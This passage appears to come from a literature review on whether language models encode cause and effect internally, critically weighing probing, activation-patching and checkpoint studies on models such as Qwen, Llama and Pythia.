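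That is the most direct evidence so far that predicting the next token can produce an internal causal model that the network uses. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows only that a causal model can be reconstructed from an agent's choices, which leaves open what is inside the agent, and the tests of the small transformer that learned transitivity covered only its answers. Puzzlingly, the edit was in layer 3, where the probe for that arrow was right only 40% of the time.

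The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the training text described interventions. Ordinary text often does too, but it doesn't label every intervention or include thousands of worked counterfactuals in a fixed format. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) also found in controlled tests that success depended on diverse training data as well as on attention and the network's depth.

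### Causal direction in released language models

Ding and Zhang (2026) probed eight released models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly versions of Qwen2.5, in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They trained the probe only on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, then tested it on 80 CLadder questions where the evidence contradicts common sense, as in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe's answers matched the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

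If this holds up, a model can score low on such questions even when it has the relevant information, and the causal parrot view loses some of its support. But there is good reason to doubt the result, because the probe did almost as well on the smallest model (96.9%) as on the largest (100%). CLadder's questions require some reasoning, and it would be surprising if a model with half a billion parameters had solved nearly all of them internally. The probe may have been detecting something simpler. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the property it was trained to detect was partly confounded with the format of the question.

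The paper puts more weight on a stricter set of questions, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, both the probe and the model's own answers were right every time. This suggests that the model can tell direct causation from correlation in these templates, but the test doesn't show the paper's main finding, a gap between the information inside the model and the answers it gives.

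Their interventions also gave mixed results. They used 30 pairs of questions that differed only in which thing was supposed to cause the other. Removing the direction in activation space that separated the paired questions reduced the difference between the model's outputs for them by 96%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. So the model uses that direction to distinguish the questions, but shifting the activations along it barely affected the yes-or-no answers.

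Copying the whole activation from a matching commonsense question did more, correcting 57% of the answers that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers copied the activation at layer 27 of 28, where it may already have contained the finished answer.

Changing the question worked better than any of these edits. The same model was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 99% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. As with the Tübingen pairs, the choice revealed that there was a link. But the model could clearly use information about direction in its output, so finding that information didn't require a probe.

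### Causal wording and polarity

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), the closest work to an internal study of polarity, tests how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B handle the words "so" and "yet". The models completed sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the right answer. Changing the first clause to something like "She breaks rules" also reverses it, which means that a model can't succeed by linking "so" with "able". Without examples, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

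The researchers then patched activations between the "so" and "yet" versions. Patching at the connecting word changed Llama's answer only in the early and middle layers. Patching at the last position in the prompt flipped the answer at around layer 15 of 32. The network seems to process the connecting word early, combine it with the rest of the sentence in the middle layers, and mostly pass the result along after that. Some layers pushed the answer towards "unable" whether or not that was correct.

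To fill in the blank, a model must have learned that studying helps people pass exams, and that "so" introduces an expected result and "yet" an unexpected one. The patching traces how the model handles "so" and "yet". It doesn't show where the network stores the link between studying and passing, or whether it represents studying as a cause of passing or just as something that goes with it.

### Untrained networks and pretraining checkpoints

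Both versions of the models in that study had been trained to follow instructions, as had all eight models in the study by Ding and Zhang, so neither study can show what pretraining alone contributed. Two kinds of comparison could show this, but neither seems to have been done yet for cause and effect.

Running the same probes on a network with random weights would provide a baseline. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) did this for grammar. Probes on untrained networks relied mostly on which words were in the sentence. They did better than always guessing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on trained networks. A probe for causal polarity could similarly score fairly well on an untrained network just by detecting the word "prevents", so a high score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

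A second kind of study would follow a model through pretraining using saved copies of its weights, called checkpoints. These are public for several model families, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses them to track when simple skills emerge in OLMo, Pythia and others. No published study appears to have done the same for causal abilities.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) shows what a similar study of causality might find. Xun probed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints on tasks unrelated to causality. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the right answer almost perfectly from every model's activations. At that step, the largest model's own answers were still close to chance, and they became fairly reliable only at the end of training. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the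 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

If causal information developed in the same way, a pretrained model could fail a zero-shot test while containing what it needed to pass. But the probe's near-perfect accuracy so early in training may also mean that it was picking up surface features of the prompts. And the failed push doesn't prove that the models weren't using the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, where earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers. If a probe's direction fails to change them in that model, the probe has missed a direction that works.

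Phatak and colleagues said that GPT-3 does not inherently encode causality, but nobody outside OpenAI can run any of these checks on it because the company never released the weights.
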